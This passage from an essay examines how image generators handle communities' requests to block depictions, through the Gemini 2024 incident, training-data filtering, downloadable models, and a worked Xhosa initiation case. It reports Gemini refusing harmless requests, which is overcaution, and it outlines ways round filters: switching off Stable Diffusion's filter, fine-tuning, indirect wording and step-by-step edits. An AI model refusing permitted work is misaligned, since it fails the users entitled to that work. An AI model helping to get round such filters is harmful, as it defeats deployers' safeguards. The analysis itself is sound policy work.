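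### Refusing and correcting too much

Companies can also go wrong in the opposite direction, as Google did in the Gemini incident that Kiden and colleagues cite. In February 2024, users who asked Gemini for German soldiers from 1943 got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi uniform. Gemini also showed the American Founding Fathers as people of several races. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

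Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, described two faults the next day. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request like "someone walking a dog", but had not accounted for requests where a range is plainly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. It still refused photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any pictures of children. Neither the new model nor these narrower bans gave communities any say over pictures of themselves.

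During the six months when Gemini would not generate pictures of people, a Samoan teacher who wanted a picture of a Samoan classroom couldn't get one. A company that faces an embarrassing complaint can switch off a whole subject, which takes less work than identifying which pictures are wrong. If communities' refusals reach deployers as bad publicity, deployers will respond to many of them this way. An Aboriginal health service that needs a poster would be among the first affected if a generator stopped accepting the word "Aboriginal".

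Filters can also erase a community without anyone noticing a refusal. When OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2 in 2022, the share of captions containing "woman" fell by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". OpenAI noticed this and reweighted the remaining pictures to compensate. A similar loss might go uncorrected for a small people. If a developer dropped every photograph that might show a restricted ceremony, and most of the available photographs of that people came from festivals, the model would have little left from which to learn what they look like in everyday life.

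Rules meant to stop outsiders often block community members. In 2014 Facebook locked out Shane Creepingbear, a Kiowa man, under its ban on false names because it took his surname for a fake. A rule against fake Aboriginal presenters could easily stop real ones from using the same tools.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the request checks and output filters. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images in 2022, and users soon shared instructions for switching it off. Changes inside the model last longer, but someone with a few dozen photographs and a home computer can teach it what its developer removed. People can also keep using older versions, as many did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Stability AI filtered the training data more strictly for version 2.0.

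The remaining places where a refusal might be honoured are the sites that host models and the outlets that publish pictures. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models built to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media then found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A community could still reasonably ask a host to remove a model trained on its ceremony, since such a model has a name, a page and an uploader. Removing it would at least stop casual users, which is all that most rules do, but would not affect a general model that can depict the ceremony along with many other things.

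### An initiation that should not be shown

Many Xhosa men in South Africa become adults through *ulwaluko*, an initiation that includes circumcision and a period of seclusion. By custom, initiated men don't discuss the details with outsiders. In 2018 traditional leaders objected to *Inxeba* (*The Wound*), a film set at an initiation camp, and an appeal tribunal gave it a rating that kept it out of ordinary cinemas until a court overturned the decision. The film's lead actor, Nakhane, is an initiated Xhosa man, and Nelson Mandela described his own initiation in his 1994 autobiography. So a refusal would have both strong support and serious opposition among Xhosa people, and developers have probably already trained models on accounts of the rite.

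Suppose traditional leaders asked a deployer not to show *ulwaluko*, and the deployer agreed. Its rule bans pictures of the rite and the seclusion, but permits portraits, daily life and the party a family gives when a son comes home. The table shows how the rule might handle some likely requests. These outcomes are estimates because nobody has applied such a rule.

| Request | What would probably happen |
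|---|---|
| "An *ulwaluko* ceremony" | A word list blocks it |
| Initiates, using the isiXhosa word *abakhwetha* | A short word list misses it; a language model applying the written rule probably catches it |
| Young African men in blankets and white clay beside a grass hut, with no people named | A word list misses it; a language model may recognise it; an image classifier may catch it, along with pictures of other peoples who use white clay |
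| Young men beside a hut, then edits that add the blankets and the clay | The deployer catches it only by checking the whole conversation or the final picture |
| An invitation to the party for a son home from initiation | A word list may block it by mistake; a language model should allow it |
| An initiated Xhosa man wants an illustration of the rite for his memoir | The deployer refuses him along with everyone else |
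| Any of these, on a downloaded model | Nothing stops it |

The rule would stop most people who ask for the ceremony openly, and they are probably the majority of those who ask. A teacher or travel blogger who types the name and is refused will usually pick another subject. Someone determined to see the ceremony will get a picture by the third or fourth attempt, but it will be partly invented, and they could learn more from the film.

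Cleaning the training data would add limited protection, because the generator would then make up a rite, probably from other African ceremonies. Leaders who mainly want to protect a secret may accept that. If they want to stop outsiders from presenting a false picture of Xhosa manhood, only blocking the request helps.

The rule also needs an exception for warnings. Boys die from botched initiations most years, and in 2014 a Dutch doctor published photographs of the injuries online. Traditional leaders complained, but South Africa's Film and Publication Board decided that his site had educational value. A nurse should be able to get a leaflet about the danger signs of infection. It can show a wound dressing and a clinic's phone number without showing the rite, so the deployer would rarely have to choose between helping her and respecting the leaders' objections.

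The man writing his memoir is the hardest case, because the deployer can't tell who he is. Proof that he is Xhosa wouldn't be enough, because Xhosa women and uninitiated boys are also not meant to see such a picture. To serve him properly, the deployer would need a register of initiated men, which it should not keep. Even then, he could post the picture where anyone can see it.

A community that wants its members to have such pictures would do better to run its own model, as the AIAI artists do with the patterns they supply, and decide who may use it. Elders who know what the rite means could ask the man with the memoir what he plans to publish, then either lend him the model or refuse.
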